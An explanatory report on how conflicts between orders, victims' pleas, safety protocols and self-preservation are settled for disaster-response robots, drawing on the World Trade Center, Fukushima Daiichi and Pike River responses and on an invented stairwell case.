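# How disaster-response robots should settle conflicts between operators, victims, safety rules and their own survival

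## Who gives a disaster robot its orders, and how do they come into conflict?

People send disaster-response robots into places too dangerous or too tight for human rescuers, such as collapsed buildings, mines, fires and damaged reactors. Most carry cameras and other sensors so that people outside can see in, and some have an arm that can turn a valve or shift debris. *Athena* (2026), a paper on a new tracked rescue robot, places the first documented use at Chernobyl in 1986, where robots measured radiation and helped with the cleanup. *Rescue robots*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, dates practical rescue work from 2001, when researchers sent ground robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center.

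Several people can make demands on a disaster robot at once. The operator controls or directs it during the mission and reports to the incident commander, the official in charge of the whole emergency response at the site. People on scene, such as victims, bystanders or relatives, belong to no team and may want something else entirely. The robot is also constrained by safety and medical rules and by its physical limits, since it can run out of power or fall through a floor. These demands are often compatible. When they conflict, who decides depends largely on how much of the robot's behaviour humans control.

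### Types of robot and degrees of autonomy

Ground robots usually run on tracks, which keep them stable and let them carry heavier loads. Legged robots are more agile, and four-legged ones have matured quickly. Most finalist teams used them in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest that the US defence research agency held from 2019 to 2021, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026) describes robotic dogs locating trapped people through thick smoke. Snake robots fit into gaps in rubble, drones survey large areas fast, and marine robots work on or under water. In the Guangxi floods of July 2026, drones restored mobile networks and robotic boats replaced rescuers in dangerous water, according to China Daily's *Unmanned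 emergency solutions save lives* (2026).

The conflicts a robot can face depend partly on its type. A drone mapping a district from 200 feet is unlikely to pick up anyone's requests, but a ground robot may stop within arm's reach of someone who has waited two days for help.

In teleoperation, a person remotely controls each of the robot's movements. With partial autonomy, the person might set a destination while software handles steering, balancing and avoiding obstacles. A fully autonomous robot carries out the whole mission without human intervention.

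Teleoperation still seems to be the norm on real missions in 2026, though the evidence is a few well-described deployments, not a count. After two earthquakes struck Venezuela on June 24, a Carnegie Mellon University team searched ruins in La Guaira with snake robots for three days and found no survivors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* reports that a team member drove the robot remotely, and *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026) compares the controls to a video game console.

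Better software exists, but teams cannot always use it on site. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission at a German chemical plant where, two weeks after a fire in November 2024, staff discovered an explosive, shock-sensitive gas in a damaged reactor. The researchers had a sensor box for their tracked robot, with software for mapping and exploration. They removed it because it had no protection against the corrosive air and needed Wi-Fi, which they could not set up in time across a safety distance of more than 200 metres. Instead, they drove the robot by hand over the manufacturer's radio, and took about ten minutes to cover the short distance to the valve they had come to open.

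Drones can be more autonomous and follow a mapping route on their own, but a person supervises and stays on call. The roboticist Robin Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, argues that better autonomy will not remove that person, because many missions exist to give people a live view of a place they cannot enter. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, by contrast, argues that legged robots need to manage without a person in the loop, because cables are short and vulnerable to attack. Both can be true, since a robot meant to give people a live view may still have to act alone when its connection fails. The autonomy now in the field is often modest. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that many deployments still rely on fixed rules and hand-tuned settings, which adapt badly when rubble shifts or a passage closes.

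### From the commander to the machine

The German mission also shows how orders reach a robot. On the morning of the deployment, the robot task force, led by regional emergency services, met the company's crisis management team. They agreed that the robot would go to the upper floor, find the reactor, and turn one valve by at least 45 degrees so that an inert gas could flow in. Operators from the Technical University of Darmstadt then drove the robot and controlled its arm. A member of the crisis team joined them for the drive, confirmed from the camera images that this was the right reactor, and helped identify the valve.

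By the time an order reaches a teleoperated robot, it has become a command like "left track forward", without the reasons behind it. Software that receives only joystick movements cannot weigh an order against a victim's request, because it has no information about what the order is meant to achieve.

The chain of command is also untidy, because people other than the operator watch or need what the robot sees. Murphy mentions experts and decision makers looking over operators' shoulders at Hurricane Harvey. In La Guaira, rescue workers and civilians watched the snake robot's images while the driver worked. Howie Choset, who led the team, told Stepler of sitting outside a building with a woman who did not know whether her husband was alive. In *Robin Murphy* (2025), an interview in Uncrewed Systems Technology, Murphy explains that freeing a survivor takes ten hours on average and that construction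 engineers need the robot's sensor feed to plan the work.

### Four sources of demands, six conflicts

A disaster robot faces four kinds of demand: orders, pleas, protocols and self-preservation. Orders come from the operator, who may be relaying the commander's. Pleas are requests that people on the scene make to the robot. Pleas can strongly influence human rescuers, as at the November 2026 building collapse that Firehouse covered in *Cries for Help Kept Rescuers Digging at Brooklyn Building Collapse Site* (2026). Protocols are safety or medical rules fixed before the mission, such as a gas limit or a procedure for triage, which means sorting injured people by the urgency of their need and their chance of survival. Self-preservation is behaviour that protects the robot from damage, entrapment or loss of power. It matters to the robot's owners and to the next victim the robot might reach,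 though the robot itself has no stake in its survival.

Four sources make six possible pairs:

- Order and plea. The commander has assigned the robot to one building, and a man outside another begs it to look for his daughter there first.
- Order and protocol. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, flight restrictions kept drones below 200 feet. An order to climb higher for a wider view would have broken them.
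- Order and self-preservation. An operator sends a drone across a lava field from which it may not return. Murphy considers such a loss small if it helps to evacuate people safely.
- Plea and protocol. A man with a slab across his legs asks the robot to pull it off. A medical rule forbids this until the right drugs are at hand, because the sudden release of pressure can bring on fatal shock and kidney failure.
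- Plea and self-preservation. A child in the dark asks the robot to leave its lamp on, and the lamp drains the battery that the robot needs to get out.
- Protocol and self-preservation. A contamination rule keeps the robot inside the hazard zone until a crew can wash it down, while acid attacks its seals. (Corrosion did damage the seals and tracks of the robot at the German plant.)

Orders from a single source can also conflict, when two people with authority tell the robot to do opposite things. The German mission involved at least six bodies: the company's crisis team, the regional emergency services, the local fire department, the plant's own fire brigade, a national rescue robotics centre and the university. Lichtenfeld and colleagues report no disagreement among them. But the fire services managed safety on site while the regional services led the task force, so one could have called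 the robot back and the other sent it on, both acting within their roles.

Such a clash can happen without anyone intending it. During the response to Hurricane Michael, two drone squads were working in adjoining areas when one chose a mapping region that overlapped the other's. By coincidence, both drones entered the overlap at the same time and altitude. The more experienced squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and abandoned its mission. Murphy could not establish whether the second squad ever noticed. Each flight was acceptable on its own, but neither squad had considered the combination when planning.

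### Who settles the conflict

When a robot is teleoperated, the people at the console settle these conflicts, whatever the robot's software contains. At the German plant, the fire brigade planned to fly a drone indoors to give the robot's operators a second view. The radio signal did not carry through the building, so the crew called off the flight and used another drone outside to read a flowmeter. The plan conflicted with the drone's safety, and people who knew the purpose of the flight found a substitute.

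When no person chooses which demand prevails, the outcome depends on the software, usually on a setting that somebody made earlier for another purpose. During the 2018 Kilauea eruption, a pilot started an autonomous image-collection program, and the drone hovered instead of climbing. The pilot eventually found that an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the US mainland was still in the configuration menu. The program had put the old limit above the current order, though nobody on the team had decided that it should. Engineers can also build priorities among commands into software deliberately, but a priority order, a ranking of which demand prevails, can be present without anyone having thought of it as one.

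Field tests suggest that robots face more serious safety problems without an operator. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared robots working with and without operators over 16 real-world search missions adapted from the Subterranean Challenge. Nearly all of the higher-risk safety events happened under full autonomy, when operators could neither prevent a failure nor limit the damage. This is a reason to keep people at the console, but not to trust them blindly. One operator in the same tests said that in unfamiliar surroundings they would not know enough to protect the robot, and Murphy attributes more than half of the failures in robot deployments to human error.

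When the radio or cable connection breaks, control passes from the operator to the robot whether or not anyone planned for it. Concrete rubble blocks radio signals, and *HRI Challenges Influencing Low Usage of Robotic Systems in Disaster Response* (Hoque, Riya and Sun, 2024) calls for robust rules on what a robot does when it loses communication. A designer has to choose whether the robot halts, retraces its route or carries on.

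### The stairwell

An invented case shows why that choice matters. A tracked robot is on the ground floor of a collapsed apartment block. On the commander's instruction, its operator orders it down a corridor to a stairwell that rescuers hope will take them to the upper floors. Halfway along, the robot's microphone picks up the voice of a woman trapped behind a fallen wall, who asks it to stay with her. The gas level is 8 percent of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration that will burn, and rising. The protocol requires withdrawal at 10 percent because a spark from the motors could ignite the gas. The battery is at 25 percent, and the trip back will use 22 percentage points.

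The robot has orders to go forward, the woman is pleading with it to stay, and its battery level is a reason to turn back. The protocol still allows all three but will soon allow only turning back. Following it means leaving the woman, but it also protects her, because she would be the first to suffer from an explosion. As long as the radio works, the operator can speak to her through the robot, tell the commander where she is and ask for a new decision.

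If the link drops, the robot's default behavior determines what it does next. If it halts, it stays beside the woman, as she asked, until the gas passes the limit while its motors are still powered or it no longer has enough charge to return. If it retraces its route, it follows the protocol and survives, but leaves her behind. If it carries on, it obeys the last order it received and probably never comes back. Whoever chose the default therefore ranked the four demands, perhaps months earlier and without considering a situation like hers.

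### What research on ethics has covered

There was little guidance on such a case in 2021. For *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics*, Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021) searched five databases for academic work on the subject. They screened 429 papers, narrowed them to 42 by title and abstract, and kept six, none from before 2008. The six papers raised seven themes: fairness and discrimination, false or excessive expectations, labour replacement, privacy, responsibility, safety, and trust. Conflict between an order and a plea is not among them. The closest theme is fairness, which includes which victim a robot should report or transport first. Only one of the six papers examined actual deployments.

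The count of six somewhat understates the work that existed. The search covered only peer-reviewed work in English that used the word "ethics" together with "rescue robot" or "disaster robot", so it could have missed work that used other terms. Battistuzzi and colleagues mention a 2020 study of humanitarian drones that is not one of their six.

Much of the later work concerns drones and design. Wang, Christen and Hunt (2021), in *Ethical Considerations Associated with “Humanitarian Drones”*, reviewed the literature on drones in aid work. Chitikena, Sanfilippo and Ma (2023), in *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations*, proposed a framework of ethics and design for the response phase of a disaster. Dhara and Radianti (2025), in *Ethical and Safety Concerns for UAV-Assisted Data Collection for Disaster Management*, discussed safety and privacy when drones gather data.

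A small study from the Genoa group behind the 2021 review deals more directly with who decides. In *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024) had 21 doctoral students react to short scenes from an invented earthquake response. In one scene, which 13 of them reached, an engineer offers the incident commander a drone that can land on water but admits to having little experience with such landings. Nine of the 13 saw an ethical problem. Three students, two of whom saw none, left the decision to the commander, one of them on condition that the engineer be honest about the odds. The participants were students responding to a story, not commanders at a site, but one of them noted that the commander had the authority to decide without enough information to decide well, a difficulty that also arises in a real chain of command.

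## How were conflicting orders settled at Fukushima Daiichi?

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in northeastern Japan lost all power after the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three of the buildings. Robots have been going in ever since to measure radiation, look for leaks and, more recently, pick up grains of melted fuel. None of them were searching for survivors, so they had no pleas from victims to consider. The conflicts were between orders, protocols and the robots' survival. People, including some with no formal say over the robots, settled nearly all of them.

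### Who could give orders

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), decided what the robots should look for, and contractors did much of the driving. The first robots to film inside the reactor buildings, in mid-April 2011, were two PackBots, tracked machines of about 40 kilograms. The US company iRobot had donated them, along with two larger Warriors. Two contractors operated the PackBots as a pair. The second robot was there to help with communication and visibility, according to the archive of robot missions kept by METI, Japan's economy ministry.

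Radiation staff accompanied the operators and monitored their exposure. Fukushima Prefecture, the regional government, could apparently stop work from outside the plant. The robots' developers had little say during a mission, but they had already determined what the machines could do, which mattered a lot when a cable jammed.

Most of the detail about disputes comes from one man's blog. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* translates parts of nearly 50 posts by "S.H.", a lead PackBot operator for one of the contractors. The posts disappeared soon after word of them spread on Twitter, and the magazine could not reach S.H. to ask why. He is anonymous and often angry, and there are no replies from the people he complains about. Some of what he wrote can be checked. METI lists a PackBot mission on June 3, 2011, to examine steam on the ground floor of Unit 1, and S.H.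 described steam shooting out of the floor there on that date. This supports his account of the missions more than his account of the disputes.

According to S.H., the TEPCO employees had formal authority, but they came from headquarters and did not know the buildings well. The operators and radiation staff, eight to ten people from two companies, knew roughly where each pipe and cable ran. When TEPCO employees struggled to name a spot, the operators supplied the name, and S.H. admits that this sometimes caused bad feeling.

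### The conflicts in S.H.'s diary

On May 1, S.H. wrote that the team halts its task if it detects combustible gas, meaning hydrogen. This is the firmest rule he mentions. The PackBot's motors and internal parts were explosion-proof, but its arm and metal chassis were not completely explosion-proof, and hydrogen explosions had already blown apart buildings at the site. As written, the rule outranked any order to continue, but S.H. does not describe a mission in which it had to override one. Only one of the two PackBots carried the gas detector, so the rule depended on that robot being close enough to the other to give a useful reading.

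The previous day, a member of the radiation staff had dismissed a different safety warning. Just before a thermal-imaging job, one of S.H.'s two personal dosimeters, which measure the wearer's radiation exposure, began to sound and would not stop. S.H. asked the staff member about it and continued working after the man replied that the device had the wrong settings and added, "There is nothing wrong with it, so please continue your work."

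The explanation may well have been true. The alarm started before the work did, and S.H. also carried a second dosimeter and a badge that recorded his total dose. But he does not mention anyone comparing the readings or replacing the faulty device, and IEEE Spectrum treats the episode as neglect of workers' safety. The order to work prevailed because the person responsible for the protocol sided with it, which is a legitimate way to settle such a conflict if that person has checked the explanation.

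The operators also used radios that technically violated Japan's Radio Law, as S.H. acknowledged in a May 9 post. The PackBots' American radios used frequencies that the communications ministry had not designated. S.H. reports in the same post that officials wanted the team to switch to cables for stairs inside the buildings, but because the radio link was unreliable, not because it was illegal. The need to see inside a damaged reactor outweighed the frequency rule, and nobody in the diary argues that the rule should have counted for more.

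On May 19 the robot missions stopped. S.H. blamed a decision by Fukushima Prefecture, called everyone there trouble, "starting with the governor", and insisted that the situation should never have affected the robots. He does not explain what the prefecture had decided, so it is unclear whether it had a good reason or even meant to stop the robots. The operators wanted to continue, but they spent the day on driving practice and battery changes. The next mission inside a reactor building in the excerpts is on June 3.

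The oddest case involved a truck driver. On June 23, S.H.'s team was exploring Unit 3 with two PackBots from inside a 15-ton vehicle lined with radiation shielding. One PackBot, connected to the vehicle by a network cable, relayed radio signals so that the other could go deeper into the building. The team had laid the cable along the side of the road and put out cones. A man got out of a four-ton truck and started removing the cones. S.H. and a TEPCO employee rushed over to stop him, but he said he could not get by and drove over the cable two or three times.

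The connection dropped each time, according to the operator. The ground was soft mud and ash, which saved the cable. S.H. wrote that if it had broken, both robots would have been stranded in a high-radiation area and lost. The driver was an instrument technician from the headquarters of S.H.'s company. S.H. blamed the incident on headquarters staff not attending the coordination meetings, and reported it to his superiors.

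The driver had no authority over the mission, and the plant owner's representative was there telling him to stop, but having a truck allowed him to go ahead anyway. Ranking the operator above a passer-by doesn't give the operator a way to keep the passer-by off the cable. Practical remedies include a barrier that one person cannot move and a briefing that every company on the site must attend.

Two smaller episodes concern whether operators could refuse work themselves. On June 19, S.H. was planning no robot work for the next day because he would be the only team member available. A newly appointed government official, who conceded that he did not understand everything, ordered training for the whole team. S.H. did not argue. He telephoned a newly married junior colleague, who gave up a day off. A few days earlier, S.H. had declined to drive on a mission into the flooded basement of Unit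 1. He handed the job to a more experienced colleague and navigated instead, and he mentions no objection from anyone else. This refusal may have been accepted because he offered a substitute, so the mission could still go ahead.

### Quince and the cable

Japan's own robot, Quince, arrived on June 20, 2011. It weighs about 26 kilograms and runs on tracks, with four swivelling, tracked "legs" for climbing stairs. The Chiba Institute of Technology, Tohoku University and the International Rescue System Institute had developed it for chemical, nuclear and similar disasters, but it was not ready for the Fukushima disaster.

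*Emergency response to the nuclear accident* (Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues, 2012) describes how the developers first had to check radiation tolerance and communication. They exposed the electronics to gamma rays and found that the parts would work for more than 100 hours at the expected dose rate. They could not test the radio at Fukushima, so they tried it at Hamaoka, a similar nuclear plant. It proved too unreliable for use inside the reactor buildings, so they fitted a communication cable.

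The choice was reasonable, but it exchanged one risk for another. A robot on radio has no cable to snag. A cable carries a signal through any amount of concrete until it catches on something, and there are many places for it to catch on a staircase. PackBot operators had the same trouble. S.H. wrote that the key to climbing stairs on a cable was to avoid running over it with the robot's own tracks. His team's relay arrangement at Unit 3 was a compromise, with a cable for the first robot and radio for the second, though it put both robots at risk from a single break.

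TEPCO set Quince's tasks and supplied its operators, who had trained in a laboratory. S.H.'s team carried the robot, set it up and helped with directions. One of the first jobs was to install a water gauge in a flooded basement. It went badly on June 23 because the roller that fed out the gauge's cable kept sticking. S.H. reported that a neighbouring company had already had workers set up a gauge by hand, which was faster and exposed them to a radiation dose that turned out to be low. He suspected that TEPCO persisted with the robot so that a Japanese machine would appear on television. This was a sarcastic guess, and managers could also have wanted the practice. If he was right, TEPCO kept ordering the robot's use even though it was no longer needed to spare workers radiation.

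Other missions went better. In *Rescue Robots & Rescue Systems*, Tadokoro (2011), one of the robot's developers, lists dust sampling and radiation monitoring on the second and third floors of Unit 2.

Quince's sixth mission, on October 20, was its last. TEPCO planned to install a system that would draw gas out of Unit 2's containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor, about as fast as workers were pumping nitrogen in. The system would filter the gas and keep the vessel near atmospheric pressure. TEPCO sent Quince to survey radiation where the equipment would go, Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time. The readings ranged from 9 millisieverts an hour on the first floor to 40 on the third. At the higher rate, a worker would reach Japan's ordinary annual limit of 50 millisieverts in an hour and a quarter.

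Quince reached the top floor, but its cable failed on the way down and it stopped on the third floor. According to a later article in Nuclear Engineering International, the cable snagged; according to Hayashi, in *Fukushima's Radioactivity-Proof Cleanup Robot*, it snapped. Both could be true, since a snagged cable may break when the robot pulls on it. Hayashi also says Quince was lost on its first operation, which cannot be right because it had already been on five missions. The underlying weakness was apparently the cable rewinder, which the developers had not designed for such long lengths of cable.

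The operators could not drive the robot out once the link broke, so nobody had to decide whether to give it up. TEPCO said it was studying what to do next, and the robot was still on the third floor the following August. The survey data had come back along the cable before it failed, so the mission had largely served its purpose.

Two replacement robots went to the plant in February 2012. Nuclear Engineering International describes a fully automatic cable winder meant to prevent tangles, and a radio in addition to the cable. The operators' screen showed a camera view of the winder and the length of cable unwound, so that they could spot problems early. The developers had also simplified the controls for novices, for example with one button that collected all the sensor readings. These changes help a person stay in contact with the robot or drive it well, but they don't settle what the robot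 should do by itself once contact is lost.

### A robot cut loose and a mission called off

In February 2017, operators decided to abandon a robot inside the containment vessel of Unit 2. TEPCO had sent the scorpion-shaped machine, built by Toshiba, to look beneath the reactor, but one of its tracks jammed on the way. When the operators could not free it, they cut its cable and left it there. The radiation was too high to send someone in to fetch it, and in this case, at least, the usual view that a worker's health matters more than a robot clearly applied.

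Limits on workers' radiation exposure led TEPCO to stop a robot mission in August 2024, before the robot had entered the vessel. TEPCO was about to collect its first sample of melted fuel from Unit 2, less than three grams of an estimated 880 tons in the three reactors. The robot was an extendable device about 22 metres long, which workers would push in and pull out with a series of 1.5-metre pipes. ABC News' *A robot's attempt to get a sample of the melted nuclear fuel* reports that the workers noticed five of the pipes were in the wrong order. They could not rearrange them in the time their radiation limits allowed, so the work stopped. TEPCO's president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa, said that "the decision was to stop and not push when there was a concern."

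The order to proceed conflicted with a limit on human exposure, and the limit took precedence. In 2011, by contrast, S.H. had kept working despite an alarm. Two incidents are weak evidence that TEPCO had learned its lesson, especially since the circumstances were very different. In April 2011 the plant was still in crisis, and each day without information could do harm. By 2024 the fuel had been lying there for thirteen years, and a delay of some weeks did little harm beyond embarrassment, so the protocol was easier to obey.

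The halt also shows that a remote mission can depend heavily on people near the reactor. The device worked by remote control once inside, but workers in protective suits had to prepare it by hand, and their mistake and their limits determined whether it went in. In 2011, S.H. and his colleagues also steered from close to the reactors, because the plant had no communications network for steering from farther away.

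### The arm in Unit 2 and the plans for AI

Robots at the plant are still generally controlled remotely. In August 2025, TEPCO sent a PackBot and a four-legged Spot into one of the damaged reactor buildings to prepare for debris removal, according to The Star's *Robots deployed for Fukushima radioactive debris removal* (2025). The largest recent machine is a 4.6-ton arm with 18 axes of movement that extends to 22 metres. According to *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026), a statement from IRID, the research institute that led the work, manufacture began in Britain in 2018 and the arm reached Japan in July 2021. After nearly five years of tests and checks, IRID moved it to the plant on April 7, 2026.

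On October 2, TEPCO put the arm into Unit 2's containment vessel. The arm will cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water jets, collect images and 3D measurements, and then take a few grams of debris. The work should take about half a year, and two earlier rounds collected about 0.9 grams of debris in total, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). Operators control the arm remotely, and it was first used after four postponements, according to いわき民報's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026), a report in the local newspaper Iwaki Minpo. The postponements suggest that TEPCO still puts caution ahead of the timetable.

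The government and TEPCO now want robots that need less steering. Ida (2026), in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*, reported in August that they would launch a consortium on such robots. 홍 (2026), in *日후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 ‘AI 로봇’ 투입*, a Korean summary of reporting by the Japanese business daily Nikkei, adds that they aim to set it up by the end of 2026, probably with AI start-ups, manufacturers and universities. The candidates include drones that inspect buildings, robots that gather data, and arms that cut up and remove pipes. METI intends to budget about 400 billion yen. TEPCO needs the robots because it must clear areas where people can hardly work before it starts removing debris from Unit 3 in bulk, which it plans to do in fiscal 2037.

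One smaller project has already won public funding. *過酷環境下の遠隔作業におけるフィジカルAIを搭載したロボット活用技術の開発を開始* (2026), a press release from the robotics company Kufusha (クフウシヤ), announces a joint project with the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a University of Tokyo laboratory and three other firms. The partners will test whether robots can perceive and judge conditions in high-radiation areas, and so support or replace both skilled operators and the workers who prepare a site. Kufusha lists the current dependence on skilled operators among the problems to solve.

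### What more autonomy would change

Autonomy would help most when a robot loses its link to its operators. If Quince had been able to retrace its route without instructions, a broken cable would not by itself have stranded it, though it might still have had to get clear of the snag. The same ability would have protected the two PackBots from the truck. In both cases the operators would almost certainly have wanted the robots to return, so returning by default would have carried out their wishes.

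Autonomy would also transfer many small decisions about movement from operators to the robot. On June 3, 2011, the PackBots could not climb the slippery slope out of Unit 1. The operators took running starts, jostled the robots to find grip and eventually got them out. An autonomous robot in that position would have to choose between trying again and saving its battery, and its choice would depend on how its developers had trained or programmed it.

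Alarms are harder to handle. A robot that always stops when a sensor sounds would have treated a badly configured device like a dangerous dose, but one that dismisses implausible readings might someday dismiss a correct one. In 2011 a radiation officer made that judgement in a few seconds and apparently left no record. With an autonomous robot, somebody would have to decide beforehand who may override an alarm, and the system could log each override with a name and a reason. Kufusha's project covers this to some extent, since one partner is responsible for data processing that combines safety with auditability.

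Some decisions would stay with the people who make them now. The prefecture could still halt the work, TEPCO would choose which floor to survey, and a driver in a hurry could move the cones.

The 2024 mission stopped because workers were running out of permitted exposure time. If robots take over the preparation as well, as Kufusha and its partners hope, no worker's dose limit will force a pause when five pipes are in the wrong order. This is good for the workers, but the limit also gave people a reason to stop and investigate. TEPCO would need some other trigger, such as a rule that the robot halts whenever the equipment does not match the plan.

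Operators like S.H. would lose influence. Their authority was informal and came from knowing the buildings better than the managers did. If that knowledge moves into maps and trained models, more decisions will be made by developers, who are seldom at the site, and by the TEPCO staff who approve the settings. Tadokoro told Hayashi that users often do not understand how robots can help, while researchers do not know what is needed on the scene. In 2011 the operators could partly make up for this lack of understanding during the mission by refusing a route or suggesting another. With a more autonomous robot, they would need to take part when the developers write its rules.

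## Who decides when robots search collapsed buildings and mines?

At Fukushima, TEPCO chose the robots' tasks and there was nobody inside to rescue. At a collapsed building or a mine explosion, people may still be alive, relatives may be waiting nearby, and several agencies may each believe they are in charge. Robots often come with an outside team of researchers or soldiers, who need permission to start.

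### Who can stop a search

One official normally runs the response, but several other people can stop part or all of a search:

- The incident commander can end it altogether, or change its purpose from rescuing the living to recovering the dead.
- Structural engineers mostly advise. They cannot usually order anyone out, but a commander who hears that a wall is moving will rarely keep people under it.
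- The leader of a search team can withdraw the team, or keep it out of a space that looks too dangerous.
- A mines inspector may be able to forbid an activity that could seriously harm someone, even when another agency is running the rescue.
- Police usually control access to the site, and sometimes they run the response themselves.

Under the American incident command system, a safety officer can also stop an unsafe act without waiting for the commander. Any of these people might keep a robot out, so it goes in only if whoever is in charge orders it and nobody else blocks it.

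### The World Trade Center, 2001

The first robots reached the World Trade Center on the evening of September 11, 2001, with the newly formed Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), directed by John Blitch, a retired army officer. Blitch and Robin Murphy, who led one of its teams, had expected to work under Raymond Downey, the head of special operations at the New York fire department (FDNY), according to SpaceNews' *Robot “babies” go where rescue workers and dogs cannot*, but Downey died when the towers fell.

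*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes who gave the robots access. Until the morning of September 13, a robot team would talk to a sector chief or another official on the rubble, who pointed them to a void, a gap in the debris where someone might have survived. The teams worked under the fire department, the police or the National Guard. After that, access became more formal, and the robots mostly went in with search teams from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), usually one from Indiana.

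The FEMA team leader was responsible for the researchers' safety and chose which robots and operators to take. Leaders preferred simple machines and people with experience of disaster sites. They turned down the PackBot, a model later sent into Fukushima, because it was obviously still a prototype. For an especially dangerous void, the plan was to train a FEMA specialist quickly and leave the civilian researchers behind. CRASAR unofficially sent two robots into nearby damaged buildings, which had low priority partly because their occupants had probably escaped.

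Officials called the robots out for eight shifts between September 11 and 21, but operators used them on only four, sending them into eight voids. The average time inside a void was 6 minutes 44 seconds, and the longest was under 25 minutes. On one 12-hour shift, the team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting.

Safety concerns caused much of the waiting. Operators often had to leave the rubble before they reached the void, and human search teams could go a whole shift without getting onto the pile. The rubble also limited the robots, since most openings were less than a metre wide and still hot. Cables snagged, and one robot lost a rubber track that heat had probably softened. Rescuers had little patience with slow machines and walked away several times, so operators learned to keep a robot switched on and deliver a picture within two minutes.

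Murphy documents a conflict between searching and crane work at the site. A crane had opened a network of tunnels, and the searchers had 20 minutes to look inside before the cranes restarted and everyone had to leave. A person could have crawled in, but getting permits for a safe entry would have taken longer, so the team sent the Solem, a 15-kilogram radio-controlled robot more than three times as fast as the others. Seven minutes in, on its way back, it lost its radio link. The operators pulled on its safety rope, but the rope broke and they never recovered the robot. Murphy attributes the loss to the radio failure. The deadline may have contributed, since it favoured a fast robot on radio over a slower one on a cable, but that is an inference.

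In another run, a robot drove from street level down into a boiler room and caught its cable on steel bars on the way back up. It had already supplied information showing that the void was promising, and people with authority over the site decided to act on it. Rescue workers shored up the opening and went in, collecting the robot as they passed.

The robots used in the 9/11 search found no survivors. They found about ten sets of remains, according to EHS Today's *What Roboticists Learned From 9/11 Search and Rescue Efforts* (2002). Murphy reports that search team members repeatedly watched the video from inside one hollow steel beam and recognised only one set. Firefighters in Florida later noticed two more on the tape. A tired commander who decides from a robot's pictures that a void is empty could miss a living person in the same way.

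### Pike River, 2010

On November 19, 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine on the west coast of New Zealand's South Island. Two men got out and 29 died. The *Commission's Report* of the Pike River Royal Commission, the official inquiry, found that police led the response and made the major decisions in Wellington, the capital.

Countries differ in who runs a mine emergency. In the Australian states of Queensland and New South Wales, the mining company's managers control the recovery operation. In New Zealand, police headquarters took charge within two hours of the Pike River mine explosion, apparently without consulting the company or other agencies. The national emergency system called for one incident controller at the site, but police set up three levels of command, according to the Royal Commission on the disaster. Mining experts at the mine helped write a risk assessment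 for each hazardous activity. Each assessment went to Superintendent Gary Knowles in Greymouth and then to Assistant Commissioner Grant Nicholls in Wellington for approval, though neither man had mining expertise.

RNZ (2012) reported that Knowles was supposed to have the final say on whether a rescue team went in, but his superiors kept that decision. The labour department added to the confusion because its power was to prohibit activities that might cause serious harm, but its staff also reviewed plans at all three levels. Some police thought the mines inspector had to authorise every plan.

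Police had reasons for deciding at a distance. They thought the decision to enter or seal the mine was too weighty for one person, and Knowles stayed mostly in Greymouth so that he could think away from the emotional atmosphere at the mine. But this also kept him away from the best advice, because at least seven of the country's 13 most highly qualified coal mine managers were at Pike River. The Otago Daily Times reports that one of the commissioners, the head of mine safety in Queensland, asked Nicholls why he had not handed control to a specialist at the mine.

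#### Gas and the calls for entry

Methane can explode when it makes up between 5 and 15 percent of the air, and a watch battery holds many times the energy needed to ignite it. Before anyone went in, the rescue experts wanted representative gas samples from the workings and evidence about whether anything was burning. They had neither, because the explosion had cut off readings from the mine's sensors. Staff lowered tubes down the ventilation shaft and drew up air with a stomach pump borrowed from an ambulance crew. Moving air probably diluted these samples, so the real gas concentrations may have been at least twice what the samples showed.

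The commission concluded that there had been no safe window for rescuers after the explosion at Pike River and that the decision to stay out was correct. Many people had believed that an explosion burns off the methane and leaves a safe period, and teams had entered two nearby mines soon after explosions in 1926 and 1967. But at the Raspadskaya mine in Siberia in 2010, a second explosion killed 19 rescuers about four hours after the first. Rescuers at Pike River would also have had little time to search. Their breathing sets lasted four hours, and their rule was to use a third of that for searching, a third for leaving and a third as a reserve. The head of the Mines Rescue Service considered the resulting 80 minutes of searching much too short.

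The Pike River Royal Commission records that in the first five days the public had high expectations of a rescue, then grew frustrated when none came. Officials had encouraged those hopes. On the morning after the explosion Peter Whittall, who spoke for the mining company, told reporters that men might be sitting by an air pipe, "wondering why we are taking our time getting to them." The families' organised campaign came later and sought to recover the bodies. In May 2011 their lawyers convened a meeting that agreed to start planning a re-entry. International Coal News reported that their spokesman, Bernie Monk, still maintained after the commission had finished its work that local people believed the mine could be re-entered.

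Hope that people were still alive delayed preparations to seal the mine, though it did not persuade police to let rescuers in. Sealing starves a fire of oxygen and may prevent further explosions, but it can also set one off, and it is unacceptable while someone might be alive inside. On November 20, mines rescue staff judged survival only remotely possible and wanted to start investigating sealing. Labour officials told them the next day that nobody would approve it unless it was clear that everyone was dead. On November 23, police agreed to prepare for the arrival of an Australian machine that pumps inert gas into mines, but added, "we don't want it in the car park," because people would think the rescue was over. The machine started work on December 1, after three more explosions.

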